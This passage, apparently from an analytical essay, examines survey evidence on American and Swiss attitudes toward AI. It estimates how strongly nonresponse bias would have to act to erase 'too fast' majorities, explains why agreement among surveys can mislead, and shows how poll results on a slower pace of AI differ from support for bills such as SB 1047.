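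The Swiss respondents judged whether AI should make decisions such as approving loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Averaged across seven such decisions, the share who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 percent. Unless the two surveys attracted different kinds of people in the first place, this rise is probably real and not caused by the change in who finished. If the 2022 survey had kept 72 percent of its starters instead of 65, the extra people would have made up about a tenth of its sample. Almost nine in ten of them would have had to give the most negative answer to bring the 2022 figure up to 30 percent.

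### Do random samples give the same answer?

On the pace of AI development, polls with random samples give similar results to AIPI's, which suggests that AIPI's majorities don't come mainly from the habits of web panel members. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

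Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows nearly the same majority on Pew's own panel, and YouGov (2026) and Fox News asked similar questions. The last column of the table gives the relative response rate, k, at which the "too fast" majority would fall to 50%.

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | Too slow | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | 60% | 6% | 1.5 |
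| Pew, February | Probability panel | 63% | 2% | 1.7 |
| YouGov, May | Opt-in panel | 71% | 2% | 2.4 |
| AP-NORC, September | Probability panel | 64% | 8% | 1.8 |

In the AP-NORC poll, the majority would shrink to 58 percent if people who held that view were 1.3 times as likely to take part as everyone else (k = 1.3), which is about the effect topic interest had in the 2004 experiment. "Too fast" and "too slow" would be equally common only if people with the first view were eight times as likely to take part as people with the second.

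Answers to these questions now differ more by party than answers to Pew's 2025 question about concern did. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast". If Democrats replaced Republicans in a tenth of the sample, the result would be about 2 points too high, which is still far too small an error to eliminate the majority.

On other questions, too, more Americans are negative about AI than positive. Roser found this in all five surveys in a comparison of 2026 surveys that deliberately left out opt-in polls, though the margin varied greatly. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 percent expected the reverse, so a k of 1.6 between the two groups would erase the difference. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports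 42 percent negative and 17 percent positive, a difference that would take a k of 2.5 to erase.

A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AIPI's 2023 figure of 76 percent came from a different question, but it no longer looks like the result of an unrepresentative sample.

### Why agreement can mislead

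Five surveys that agree are less convincing if the same people are missing from all of them. Suppose each survey has a typical random error of 3 points, independent of the others, and they all share an error of 5 points because people who distrust pollsters never take part. One survey would then typically be off by

√(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 points

and the average of all five by

√(3² ÷ 5 + 5²) ≈ 5.2 points

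The other four surveys barely help. Even a hundred of them would leave the shared error of 5 points untouched.

Four of the surveys Roser compared used standing panels that recruit at random, mostly by post, and Quinnipiac called random phone numbers. People who ignore pollsters' letters probably ignore their calls too. Agreement between these surveys rules out a fault specific to one panel, but it can't show what people who avoid all surveys think.

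Agreement between an opt-in poll and a probability panel is somewhat stronger evidence, because the two tend to have different errors. In Pew's benchmark study, the probability panels had too many voters, while two of the three opt-in samples came within a percentage point of the true turnout. Those two did much worse on employment and government benefits. If probability panels showed a "too fast" majority because they had too many politically active people, YouGov's opt-in panel should probably have shown a smaller majority, but it showed a larger one.

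### From a slower pace to a particular bill

People can think AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular law. SB 1047 would have required safety plans, which might or might not have slowed AI down. Someone who wants a slowdown mainly because they worry about jobs could see nothing useful in the bill, and someone else could think it too weak. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 25 percent said the bill wasn't aggressive enough.

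People also disagree about who should make the rules. A December 2025 Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters wanted AI companies to develop the technology carefully. Asked who should oversee it, 28 percent chose the tech industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. A state senator could cite the 8 in 10 to support a state bill, even though only about a quarter of the voters polled wanted states in charge.

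Whether voters prefer state or federal regulation also depends on how the question is worded. Bold Decision found that Californians preferred federal to state action on AI by 51 to 25 percent. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead and 34 percent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

Campaigners often ask about a bill's provisions one at a time, and they have continued to do so since SB 1047. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) describes a poll in which Massachusetts voters generally supported nine regulatory steps, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Asking this way can identify popular provisions, but it makes a bill look more popular than it is if people like the parts and have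 doubts about the whole. In California, most of AIPI's respondents supported every provision in the July poll, yet 38 percent weren't sure whether their representatives should vote for the bill. Almost half said that a representative's support for it wouldn't affect their own vote.
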